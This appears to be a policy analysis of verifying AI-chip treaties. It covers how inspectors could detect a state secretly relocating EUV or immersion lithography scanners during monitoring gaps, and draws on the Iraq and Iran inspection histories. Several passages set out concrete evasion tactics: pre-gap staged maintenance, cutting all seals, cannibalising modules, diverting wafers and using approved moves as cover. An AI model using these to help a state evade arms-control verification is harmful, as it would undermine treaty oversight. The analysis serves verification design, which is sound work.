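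Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposed portal monitoring at fabs early on, as part of a hypothetical scheme. Its monitors would look for undeclared chips going out and undeclared machines or machine parts coming in. Baker doesn't list declared machines going out, but adding them would take little extra work, since monitors have to search small parcels for chips but can ignore everything below the size limit when looking for scanner modules.

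Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, so posting 30 monitors at each would take up to 600 people. A team of that size, checking what leaves through the gate against a sensible limit, would probably catch an EUV scanner, but only until inspections were interrupted.

### Satellites

Satellites can observe a site without the host's permission. Baker notes that they were the only agreed means of verifying the first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. When the United States and Russia suspended on-site inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, they could still use their satellites.

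Commercial satellites can photograph a site in detail about once a day, sometimes more often, if the sky is clear. Suppose each truckload stands in the open for 20 minutes, and a satellite takes one usable picture at a random moment in each ten-hour working day. The chance of photographing any given truckload is then one in 30, and the chance of photographing at least one is about 49 percent for 20 truckloads and 69 percent for 35. These figures are illustrative, and a state could lower the odds by loading at night or under a roof.

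A picture of a truck outside a fab proves very little, because trucks visit fabs every day. Removing a scanner also leaves the building intact, unlike the removals in Iraq, where satellite images showed that whole buildings had vanished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

Heat and power aren't much help either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites research suggesting that satellite images and electricity data can confirm that a fab has shut down. But if each EUV scanner draws 1.2 megawatts and the scanners use 10 percent of a fab's electricity, as given earlier, a fab with 20 of them draws about 240 megawatts. Switching one scanner off lowers that by half a percent, which ordinary variation would hide. Satellites are much better at detecting a new receiving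 hall being built, because the construction stays in view for months or years. They would miss an old fab being converted if all the work was indoors.

### Customs and air cargo

Moving a scanner across a border leaves records besides the export licence and customs declarations. Airport staff handle the crates, and flight-tracking websites log most cargo flights. Customs and air-cargo staff check or record every declared shipment. Some of these records are held in another country, where the state moving the scanner can't delete them, and they remain available after it has expelled the inspectors.

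But a declaration can be false, as Toshiba Machine's export papers were. A state could also send the modules by land or sea to a friendly neighbour whose customs officers have orders not to inspect them. Even the Oregon-to-Ireland transfer, which filled four 747s, seems to have become public mainly because Intel announced it. Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland* cites a company update as its source.

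Ansari rates customs data analysis as usable now, citing a study that looks for hidden supply chains in trade statistics. The study used the customs codes for chips and for heating and cooling machinery. Scanners have a different code, so researchers would have to extend the method. It is also better suited to finding a steady flow of smuggled goods than to finding a single undeclared shipment.

A domestic move leaves none of these records, and at most a haulage firm's delivery note, which the state can destroy.

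### Suppliers of gases and parts

Companies that supply a fab see its orders every week or month, and foreign suppliers can keep tracking them during an inspection gap. A new customer for EUV resist or ultra-pure hydrogen would interest them, but the state doesn't need to create one. A relocated scanner uses roughly what it used before, so the declared fab can keep ordering the same amounts and send some to the new site.

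Resist would be easy to supply to the new site in secret. At the earlier rate of 4,100 wafers a month with 20 EUV layers each, the scanner needs 82,000 coatings a month. If each coating takes 3 millilitres, that is about 250 litres, which fits in a van. Hydrogen is bulkier, but the state can make it at the new site. Spare parts are harder to hide because ASML knows how often they wear out. But an order for a new collector looks the same whether the scanner is in its declared bay or 300 kilometres away.

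Suppliers' records may be more useful for exposing a move afterward than for catching it in time. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding. It told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Baker cites this contradiction from an IAEA report, which concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. The documents had existed for years before they helped expose the false explanation. If a state moves a scanner during a gap of a few months, inspectors might not see the invoices until the scanner has printed the chips.

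### Employees and intelligence agencies

People inside the fab are best placed to recognise a removal. The removal crew knows what it is packing, anyone working in the clean room can see an empty bay, and production planners have to send wafers to other scanners. Outside contractors may notice too. Rigotec, for example, supported the installation of ASML machines at Intel's Irish fab round the clock, working with international teams over 60 months. A state that wanted secrecy would use its own riggers, but it couldn't easily keep the whole shift out of the clean room.

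Many of these people would have no reason to be suspicious. A manager could tell them that the scanner is leaving for refurbishment or going to another plant that needs it more. They might not know that inspectors have a list of scanners, or that nobody has told the inspectors about the move. Those who do know would need a safe way to report it and a willingness to risk prison.

The chance of a report depends partly on how many people know about the move. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people know and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of telling an outsider during the gap. The chance of at least one report is then 63 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it falls to 18 percent, and if the state also limits the secret to 50 people, it falls to 5 percent. In reality the chances aren't independent, because fear or a good cover story affects everyone at once. Baker and colleagues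 call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

ASML's engineers work in customers' fabs and may still be in the country after the inspectors have left. If they see an empty bay, they can tell headquarters, unless the government threatens them. The government could also hide which fab had lost a scanner by barring the engineers from every fab in the country at once, just as it could by disconnecting every scanner.

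Intelligence agencies can keep working during a gap, and they have a good record of finding secret nuclear sites. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and in three of them it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. But these were whole facilities that existed for years, whereas a scanner might be in transit for five weeks. The count also leaves out any secret facility that nobody has found. A tip based on an intercepted phone call may convince the government that recorded it, but other governments have to take its word for it.

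### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an informant with a view of the gate counts the trucks carrying large crates out of a fab. Moving an EUV scanner adds 20 to 35 loads over five weeks. The other figures in this example are illustrative.

A finished fab has little heavy traffic, so perhaps ten such trucks would leave in five weeks for innocent reasons. The relocation would raise the total to between 30 and 45, which is hard to miss. At a fab under expansion, the normal figure might be 200, because builders remove their equipment and suppliers collect empty crates. The relocation would raise that to between 220 and 235. Even without a relocation, the count would differ from an average of 200 by more than 14 about a third of the time, so the informant could easily overlook the extra trucks.

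Suppose a state relocates a scanner in ten of 1,000 inspection gaps, and the informant's alarm is sensitive enough to catch nine of the ten. At the finished fab, random variation would almost never cause a false alarm, but clearing out old machines might cause one in one gap out of a hundred. At the expanding fab, an alarm sensitive enough to catch nine relocations would also go off in about 30 percent of the gaps without a relocation.

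| | Finished fab | Fab under expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent large loads in five weeks | 10 | 200 |
| Total with a relocation | 30–45 | 220–235 |
| Correct alarms in 1,000 gaps | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms in 1,000 gaps | about 10 | about 300 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | about 47% | about 3% |

An alarm at the finished fab would justify a diplomatic confrontation. At the expanding fab, an alarm raises the probability of a relocation only from 1 to 3 percent, and a government that protested every time would soon be ignored. The state can also create the second situation by starting an expansion before it removes the scanner. Rigotec's work in Ireland lasted 60 months, which suggests that an expansion could serve as an excuse for much longer than the gap.

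Inspectors at the gate don't need statistics like these, because they can weigh a crate and look inside. If ten of the 200 loads exceeded the size limit, they would have two a week to check. An empty ASML container returning to the Netherlands might look suspicious from the road, but a weight sensor would show that it was empty. Someone outside the fence needs another way to resolve an alarm. Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites, as one way to find hidden AI chips. The right to make such visits would also let inspectors into a hall suspected of receiving the scanner, but a state that has shut them out of its declared fabs is unlikely to let them into a secret one.

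### Comparing routes and machines

The table gives a rough judgement of each observer's chance of recognising a move, assuming that the state tries to hide it.

| Observer | EUV scanner across a border | EUV scanner within a country | Immersion scanner within a country | During a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the gate | high | high | moderate; needs a lower size limit | absent |
| Satellites | low | low | very low | still working |
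| Customs and air cargo | fairly high, if the papers are honest | none | none | foreign records survive |
| Suppliers | low | low | very low | foreign firms still see orders |
| Employees and intelligence | moderate | moderate | low to moderate | working, but at more risk |

The fourth premise is therefore reasonable while inspectors control the gates, and fairly good for an EUV scanner that crosses a border. For a domestic move during a gap, it depends almost entirely on people who know about the move and are willing to talk, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that the scanner had stayed in place.

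An immersion scanner is harder to notice at every stage. If it needs five trucks, the chance that a satellite photographs at least one of them falls to about 16 percent under the earlier assumptions. Fewer people have to know about the move, and the second-hand market provides an innocent explanation. Even at the quiet fab, the informant's count would rise only from 10 to 15, and random variation alone would produce a count that high about one time in twelve.

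## What inspectors can still conclude after a gap

When inspectors return to a declared fab, they need to find out whether every scanner on the list is there, whether each one is the machine the list describes, whether any left and came back, and what chips the state made in the meantime. They can see whether the scanners are there now, so the difficulty of moving one is irrelevant to that question. It matters much more for working out whether a scanner could have left and returned, and how much it could have printed elsewhere.

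### Counting and identifying the scanners

Scanners stay in fixed bays, so inspectors can walk from one to the next with the list of declared machines. Counting even 40 should take no more than a few days. If a bay is empty and the state can't produce its scanner, the scanner is missing, regardless of how long a move would normally take.

The state might try to have the same scanner counted twice by moving it from a fab the inspectors have finished with to one they haven't reached. On the earlier estimates, removing a scanner and driving it to another site takes at least three weeks for an EUV scanner and about one week for an immersion scanner. Inspectors can therefore rule this out if they count the scanners in every fab in the country within a few days. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a related precaution for AI chips, in which inspectors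 watch the exits and check whatever leaves a room they haven't searched yet.

A housing may be a dummy or lack some of its parts, so counting housings isn't enough. In nuclear inspection, the IAEA (2022) classifies such defects by how much of the declared material is missing. An item with a gross defect has lost all or most of it, one with a partial defect still contains some, and one with a bias defect lacks only a small fraction. According to Geist (2017), *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, inspectors look for gross defects by checking whether there is any nuclear material at all, for partial defects with a measurement good to about 10 percent, and for bias defects with a laboratory analysis good to 1 percent.

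The simplest test for a scanner is to watch it expose a wafer. A dummy can't do that, and neither can a real scanner without its optics. The exposed wafer may also help identify the machine. Each set of lenses or mirrors has its own small errors, which slightly shift the printed marks, so inspectors could compare the wafer with one they kept from before the gap. Ordinary maintenance also changes these errors, so a mismatch would prove little. But a close match, together with the right serial numbers on the main modules, would be hard to fake.

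### When inspectors can check only some of the scanners

A state that lets inspectors back in may still limit their time. Suppose a fab lists N scanners, D of them are missing or fake, and inspectors check n at random. Their chance of finding at least one of the D is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If inspectors check 10 of 40 scanners and one is missing, they find it with a probability of 25 percent. If two are missing, the chance of overlooking both is 30/40 × 29/39, or 56 percent, so inspectors find at least one with a probability of 44 percent.

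The IAEA starts from the chance of detection it wants, usually 20, 50 or 90 percent, and works out how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here β is the chance of missing the violation. For a fab with 40 scanners, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Scanners missing or fake | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 28 |
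| 4 | 7 | 18 |

The formula is a good approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that an exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three items in all cases that matter for nuclear inspection. For two missing scanners and a 90 percent chance of detection, the exact answer is 27 checks instead of 28.

Sampling works much better for nuclear fuel than for scanners. Geist gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold for this kind of fuel is 75 kilograms, so a state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies, and inspectors would need to test only five to have a 50 percent chance of picking a dummy. A state that wants to print chips may need only one scanner, so inspectors would have to check nearly all the scanners.

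Even in Geist's example, inspectors count all 100 assemblies and use sampling only for the slower test. They could do the same at a fab by visiting every bay and testing whether a randomly chosen sample of scanners can print. They should choose the sample on the spot, because a state that knows it in advance can make sure those scanners work.

### How much a moved scanner could have printed

If a scanner is missing, inspectors will want to know how many wafers it might have exposed by now. Let G be the length of the gap, and let r, t, i and q be the times for removal, transport, reassembly and requalification. The hidden production time is at most

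H = max(0, G − (r + t + i + q))

For a temporary removal, the state also has to take the scanner out of the hidden hall, drive it back and reassemble it in its old bay:

H = max(0, G − (2r + 2t + 2i + q))

To get an upper limit, inspectors should use the shortest credible times. For an EUV scanner, the earlier estimates give 2 + 1 + 8 + 4 = 15 weeks for a one-way relocation. A temporary removal adds another 2 + 1 + 8 weeks, for a total of 26. For an immersion scanner, if the drive takes less than a day, a one-way relocation takes 5 weeks and a temporary removal takes 8.

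Inspectors can then convert weeks into wafers. An EUV scanner completes 945 wafers a week on the earlier assumptions of 150 wafers an hour, 75 percent uptime and 20 layers per wafer.

Immersion scanners are faster but need more exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, say the type Chinese firms mostly bought in 2024 processes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. They say a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. If the relocated scanner prints only those layers and older machines print the rest, it must make roughly 24 to 48 exposures per wafer. At 40 exposures per wafer, 275 wafers an hour and 75 percent uptime, it completes about 870 wafers a week.

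The upper limits for one scanner are then:

| Gap | EUV, one-way | EUV, temporary removal | Immersion DUV, one-way | Immersion DUV, temporary removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months (13 weeks) | 0 | 0 | 8 weeks, 7,000 wafers | 5 weeks, 4,300 wafers |
| 1 year (52 weeks) | 37 weeks, 35,000 wafers | 26 weeks, 25,000 wafers | 47 weeks, 41,000 wafers | 44 weeks, 38,000 wafers |

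A two-week gap is harmless for both types of scanner. After a three-month gap, inspectors can be fairly confident that nobody printed anything on a relocated EUV scanner, but the margin is only two weeks, and the 15-week minimum for the move is an estimate. A crew that finished the move in 11 weeks would have two weeks left to print, enough for about 1,900 wafers.

A three-month gap is already too long for immersion scanners. At 60 large dies per wafer, the 7,000 wafers from one machine in eight weeks would hold 420,000 dies before defects. Fedasiuk and Torres say that yields at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC may be as low as 20 percent for its more demanding 5-nanometre process. At that yield, the state would get about 84,000 working dies, or 5 percent of the 1.6 million they give as Huawei's 2026 target. That is a lot for one machine, although these chips are weaker than those made with EUV.

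With the slowest estimates instead of the fastest, moving an EUV scanner takes 61 weeks, so it prints nothing during a year-long gap. An immersion scanner still gets 35 weeks of production after a one-way move and 26 weeks during a temporary removal. After a year-long gap, inspectors are therefore very unsure whether a missing EUV scanner has been productive, but they have to assume that any missing immersion scanner has been.

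Output also depends on the scanner's actual speed. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, assumes 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, which would cut the 35,000 wafers to 21,000. ASML slides from 2023 on the website EUV Litho show one model reaching 185 wafers an hour. At that speed and the same uptime, the total would be 52,000. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin AI chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers. One EUV scanner hidden for a year could therefore supply the processors for roughly 0.4 to 0.9 gigawatts of data centres.

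High-NA scanners take longer to move, at least 22 weeks one way and 38 weeks for a temporary removal. Inspectors would need to lower these minimums whenever the maker gets faster at moving scanners.

The formula counts exposures, but a wafer takes 50 to 120 days to go through the whole process. In the three-month case, a temporarily removed immersion scanner has only five weeks to print, so most wafers that started bare would still be unfinished when the scanner had to leave. The state could avoid this by bringing in partly processed wafers from the declared fab and sending them back there to be finished. Real output would probably be well below the formula's limit, but because of this option inspectors can't safely lower it.

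For a one-way relocation, the limit covers only wafers printed during the gap. The scanner keeps printing in the hidden hall after the inspectors return, and each week they spend looking for it adds another 945 wafers. The limits are also for a single scanner, so inspectors have to multiply them by the number missing.

### Scanners that leave and come back

If a scanner was removed and returned during the gap, inspectors will find every scanner in its bay. They then have to compare the length of the gap with the time a round trip would take, or look for traces in the machine. If the gap was shorter than 26 weeks for an EUV scanner, or 8 weeks for an immersion scanner, the state would not have had time to print anything useful elsewhere and get the scanner working again in its old bay. The scanner might still have been moved during a gap that short.

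This only works if inspectors test the scanner when they return. If they just look at the housing, the state can stack the modules, close the covers and leave the rest for later. If that takes one week instead of the eight needed to get an EUV scanner printing, hidden production in a one-year gap rises from 26 weeks to 33. If inspectors instead require the scanner to meet its full specification, the state must also requalify it, which takes at least four more weeks and leaves at most 22 for hidden production. Compared with a visual check, the full test therefore prevents at least 11 weeks of hidden production, or about 10,000 wafers.

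The state may say the scanner is under repair. That could easily be true, particularly if the maker's engineers left along with the inspectors. Inspectors should list such a scanner as unverified and come back when it works.

Seals could show more directly whether a scanner moved during the gap. The IAEA sometimes seals a container of spent fuel to an immovable object so that inspectors can tell it hasn't moved. Inspectors could likewise seal a scanner's bottom module to its pedestal and put more seals across the joints between modules. Some IAEA seals have no electronics and carry unique markings, while others use a battery-powered circuit to record every opening. If inspectors find a genuine seal intact, that scanner didn't move, and they still have continuity of knowledge for it despite the gap.

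A state that planned a removal would probably cut the seals on every scanner as soon as it expelled the inspectors, so that a broken seal wouldn't show which one had been moved. Inspectors could then check for long idle periods in each scanner's logs, an unscheduled full recalibration, or a drop in the declared fab's output. But in a fab with 20 EUV scanners, removing one reduces output by only 5 percent, and the state could blame the drop on maintenance or weak demand. It could also edit the logs. These checks might reveal a removal if the state was careless, but inspectors couldn't conclude from a lack of evidence that no scanner had been moved.

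### Ways around the arithmetic

The formula assumes that the scanner was in its bay and working when the gap began. But a state could announce maintenance a few weeks before the gap, then drain the machine, disconnect it and pack the modules behind closed covers. The rest of an EUV relocation would take 13 weeks, the length of a three-month gap. If the new hall already had a spare laser and pumps, reassembly might also be faster, and the scanner could start production before the inspectors returned.

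Inspectors should measure the gap from the last time they confirmed that the scanner was printing. If they test each scanner once a month, a two-month loss of access can mean a gap of up to three months. An authenticated record of exposures up to the last day of access would remove that extra month. The gap for each scanner ends when inspectors test it, which may be weeks after they arrive in the country.

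A state might also take modules and leave the housings. Patel lists four major components of an EUV scanner: the light source, the mask stage, the wafer stage and the optics. The state could take a different component from each of four declared scanners and combine them with a frame and support equipment to make a fifth. Inspectors who looked only at the housings would find all four in place. A test exposure on each scanner would catch this, and module serial numbers would reveal any substitutes. If inspectors had time to test only 18 of 40 scanners, they would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four stripped scanners. If the state said that a part had failed, inspectors could ask to see it, since a genuine breakdown leaves the broken part behind.

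Retired machines create a different problem, because the state removes them from the list openly. It might report scrapping an old immersion DUV scanner during the gap when it had actually moved the machine to another building. Such a scanner could still be valuable. Powers says that every lithography machine ASML had refurbished so far was a DUV model.

Baker considers the same trick at facilities that destroy AI chips and chipmaking machines. Inspectors could attend the destruction and leave cameras there, or the treaty could require that chips be stored until they are obsolete before they are destroyed. Storage would take far too long for scanners, which often remain useful for decades. Inspectors should instead keep a scanner on the list until they have seen someone destroy its optics and stages, or until ASML confirms by serial number that it has taken the machine back. If the state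 can show only scrap without the optics, inspectors should count the scanner as missing.

A state can also use an approved move as cover. Because ASML can upgrade a scanner while relocating it, the machine may legitimately be in pieces for a long time and come back with new parts. If the gap begins during such a move, the scanner is already packed, and the trucks and rented tools have an innocent explanation. The state could use the scanner at a hidden site before delivering it, or ship a second scanner along with the approved one. Crates that arrive late wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, since Chen reports that Intel moved its resist track to Ireland some months before the scanner.

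Storage on the way adds to the uncertainty. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how a Chinese company can have chipmaking tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, including one that US rules bar from having them. For an approved scanner move, inspectors should list and seal the crates at departure, set an arrival date and watch the first exposure at the new site. If a gap in monitoring interrupts this, they should count the scanners at both fabs and check the scanners' modules against ASML's records of the modules it has replaced, which the state can't easily alter because they are kept outside the country.

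### Wafers that leave while the scanner stays

A state could make unreported chips during a gap without moving a scanner. A fab with 20 EUV scanners could complete about 246,000 wafers in three months. Inspectors who later find all 20 scanners in their bays, sealed and working, would still not know where those wafers went.

The same fab could complete about 980,000 wafers in a year. Diverting 3.6 percent of them would give the state as many wafers as one relocated EUV scanner could print in that time, without the expense of a hidden production line or the risk of breaking a mirror. A state that only wants extra chips made during the gap therefore has little reason to relocate a scanner. Relocation makes more sense if the state wants to keep printing after the inspectors return, or if the agreement requires the fab to shut down and running it would attract attention.

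A chipmaker can also expose wafers on a declared scanner and finish them in another building. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs connected by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. They regard the two as effectively one fab, but US rules treat them as separate. One is under restrictions because it works on advanced chips, while the other can import many tools because it officially makes only older chips. Inspectors who counted the scanners in either building would learn nothing about what travels along the track.

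The buildings can even be in different countries. Export rules keep EUV scanners out of China, so the memory maker SK hynix does the EUV exposures for its Wuxi plant in South Korea and completes the wafers in China. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) puts the plant's capacity at 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, about 90 percent of them on the newer process that needs EUV. This shows that a company can ship large numbers of part-finished wafers over long distances, although it is easier for memory than for an AI processor, which has many more EUV layers and would need more trips.

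Baker suggests detecting unreported production by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply and monitoring purchases of chipmaking materials, in addition to checks at the gate. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors check whether a fab has the capacity it claims. After a gap in which the instruments were off, inspectors could still add up the blank wafers and resist the fab bought, subtract what is left in stock, and compare the result with declared output. They would probably notice if a third of the wafers were unaccounted for, but a few percent could easily pass as scrapped wafers and test runs.

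Memory may be easier to trace. AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten name only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as makers. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 170,000 memory wafers and 55,000 advanced processor wafers. At that ratio, 35,000 hidden processor wafers would need about 108,000 memory wafers. Unless the state had stockpiled memory before the gap or could make its own, it would have to order from foreign suppliers, who would notice an order of that size.

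## What happened to monitored equipment in Iraq and Iran

No inspectorate has ever kept a list of lithography scanners, so nobody has had to account for them after a gap in monitoring. The closest precedents are Iraq and Iran, where inspectors recorded large amounts of industrial equipment, lost access to it, and then had to work out what had happened to it.

### Tagging machine tools in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Iraq could keep many dual-use machines, meaning those with both civilian and weapons uses, but only under monitoring. The IAEA monitored the nuclear-related equipment, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) monitored the rest.

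Regular monitoring in Iraq began in August 1994. According to the United Nations (1995), inspectors had to account for every listed item until Iraq used it up, disposed of it or could no longer operate it. They made more than 600 nuclear monitoring visits in the first two years, most unannounced, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). Cameras in some factories sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, and later to IAEA headquarters by satellite.

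The most detailed count of tags comes from an Iraqi government account, *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, which lists 11,105 tags and seals, 130 cameras and 595 monitored sites by the end of 1998. Iraq was complaining that the inspectors were intrusive, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But a spokesman for the later UN inspectorate also told RFE/RL that it had tagged thousands of items. Some of the tags were on missiles, so the number of tagged machines was smaller.

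Iraq had to give notice before moving a listed machine, even within the same site. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995) records that the agency approved a number of requests to relocate equipment. Iraq complained, though, that replies often came too late and cost it money. A scanner agreement could adopt the same rule, which would settle whether a company needs permission to move a scanner between two of its own buildings.

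### The count after four years away

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 because they expected military strikes. For the next four years, the IAEA could visit only once a year, to check some uranium it had left under seal. It also studied satellite images, but considered them no substitute for inspections.

Inspections in Iraq resumed on 27 November 2002. The IAEA began with the most significant equipment it had monitored before 1998, then looked for the rest. By 17 March 2003, its inspectors had made 237 visits to 148 locations and accounted for every critical machine tool they had previously tagged, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). A few sites had new machine tools, and a few others had machines that didn't work in 1998 but had since been repaired.

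This is encouraging for anyone who may have to count scanners after a long gap, but the inspectors in Iraq had unusually good conditions. They had a list of the tagged machines, and Iraq had handed over its overdue declarations. Under threat of invasion, Iraq also promptly opened every site the IAEA asked to see.

Even with a complete count of the equipment, inspectors couldn't tell what Iraq had made in the meantime. The IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though it ran out of time to finish its review. Iraq did break the 150-kilometre limit on missile range. It had complied while inspectors were present, but between 1999 and 2002 it developed the Al Samoud-2, which experts later judged capable of flying farther. The *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) of UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, gives the absence of inspectors as one of the main reasons.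 A chip factory could likewise break a limit by printing unreported chips while all its machines stayed in place.

### What disappeared after March 2003

The inspectors left again shortly before the US-led invasion and couldn't resume monitoring afterwards. In April 2004, the IAEA reported that satellite images showed extensive removal of equipment and, in some places, entire buildings (IAEA, 2004). By October, it called the dismantlement "widespread and apparently systematic" (IAEA, 2004). The missing buildings had held milling and turning machines, electron beam welders, and flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes. The IAEA had monitored this equipment and tagged it with seals.

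To measure the loss, UNMOVIC examined images of sites it had inspected between November 2002 and March 2003. By February 2005 it had covered 353 of the 411 sites and found about 90 stripped or razed, according to its *Twentieth quarterly report* (2005). By May it had covered 378 sites, and the number stripped or razed had risen to 109. Those 109 sites had held about 7,900 monitored items. All the monitored equipment was gone from 52 of them and some of it from 44, while the other 13 had lost items stored in the open.

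The losses varied a lot by type of equipment:

| Equipment | Recorded in Iraq | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making missile hardware | 340 | 289 | 85% |
| Solid-propellant production equipment | 132 | 94 | 71% |
| Chemical reactor vessels | 98 | 53 | 54% |
| Missile testing equipment | 169 | 85 | 50% |
| Fermenters, bioreactors and jacketed tanks | 405 | 37 | 9% |

UNMOVIC thought biological sites had lost less because they were smaller and probably better guarded. Almost all the missing missile equipment had been in working order.

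The analysts couldn't see equipment inside buildings in satellite images, so they identified buildings that had been wrecked or had vanished and used the inspectors' records to work out what had been inside. Their figures therefore depend on those records and could be too low or too high. Looters may have emptied other buildings without damaging them, and UNMOVIC drew no conclusions about equipment in undamaged buildings. Some items may have been destroyed on site rather than removed. At the Al Qaa Qaa weapons complex, where the fate of about 800 pieces of chemical equipment was uncertain, fires had destroyed the stores of raw materials, and most of those materials may have burned, according to UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004).

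Inspections shortly before the 2003 invasion helped to date break-ins at monitored sites. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, found that someone had broken into every sealed structure at Muthanna, a former chemical weapons plant. Because of the looting, it couldn't tell whether Iraq's government had removed equipment from the site after 1998 or others had taken it after March 2003. But UNMOVIC inspectors had found the sealed bunkers intact and guarded in December 2002, so the break-ins there must have come later.

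### What turned up abroad

Investigators first found monitored Iraqi equipment in scrapyards. IAEA investigators photographed a yard in Rotterdam, and UNMOVIC recognised engines of a type used in the Al Samoud-2 missile. Fox News reported that UNMOVIC experts identified one from its serial number as an engine UN inspectors had tagged earlier. In June 2004, inspectors found 20 more engines in Jordan, according to HeraldNet's *U.N. finds Iraqi missile engines in scrap yard* (2004). The final count was 23 in Jordan and 22 in Rotterdam, and the authorities destroyed all 45 by the end of the year.

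In 2005, UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, asked what had happened to 326 such engines that inspectors had not had time to destroy before they left Iraq, RFE/RL reported. Even if all 45 engines came from that group, 281, or 86 percent, were still unaccounted for.

The precision machines were harder to trace. By October 2004 the IAEA had found in other countries industrial items from Iraq's monitored sites, but none of the high-quality dual-use equipment. States were supposed to report transfers of such equipment, but none had done so since March 2003. UNMOVIC also asked Iraq's neighbours whether monitored items had reached or crossed their territory. Syria and Iran replied that no relevant scrap had. By May 2005 Saudi Arabia had not answered, and UNMOVIC still could not establish where all the removed items had gone.

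Some of the equipment had probably left through Jordan. According to an UNMOVIC report cited by the Arms Control Association, 130,000 tons of scrap passed through Jordan in a year, and "a lot of high-quality industrial equipment" had also left Iraq. Inspectors searching scrapyards could find only discarded equipment, and would have been unlikely to find a milling machine that a buyer had put back to work in a private workshop.

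A single machine can take years to find even when governments cooperate. In 1990 Iraq ordered a machine for winding carbon fibre into centrifuge parts. It left Switzerland in February 1991 and reached Jordan via Singapore in July. The IAEA began looking for it in May 1994 and found it 18 months later, still in Jordan.

### Iran's centrifuges

Iran makes its own gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed inside a thin cylinder called a rotor. Some designs join several rotor sections with flexible pieces called bellows. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so plants connect them in groups called cascades.

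Under the nuclear deal that Iran signed in 2015, the IAEA monitored the production of rotors and bellows as well as the centrifuges in the enrichment plants. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying many of the deal's monitoring measures. Cameras kept running for a time, but Iran held on to the recordings. In June 2022, it ordered the removal of all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore".

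The IAEA could still count the centrifuges that Iran had installed in declared plants. Before June 2025 it had verified 125 full-sized operating cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. It couldn't tell how many more Iran had made and stored.

### Why a new camera doesn't restore the old record

The number of rotors in a country at any time is

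rotors now = rotors at the start of the gap + rotors made − rotors broken or used up

Once a camera is back in the workshop, inspectors can count the rotors Iran makes from then on, but the new footage can't show how many Iran made or broke during the gap in monitoring.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a workshop could make up to 200 rotors a month and went unmonitored for three years. It could have made up to 7,200 rotors in that time. If inspectors later found 5,000 new rotors in declared plants, between 0 and 2,200 more could be hidden. Reinstalling cameras would stop this range from growing but would not narrow it.

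Recordings from the gap would help if the cameras had kept running and nobody had tampered with the data. Without those recordings, inspectors could interview the staff and compare the workshop's production records with its purchases of carbon fibre or special steel. That might narrow the range of estimates, but the state controls most of this evidence and can claim that the missing rotors broke.

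### After the attacks of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, damaging all three main enrichment plants and the plant that made centrifuges. The centrifuge inventory was already uncertain, and inspectors now also don't know how many of the 20,000 verified machines survived or whether Iran had moved any out before the strikes.

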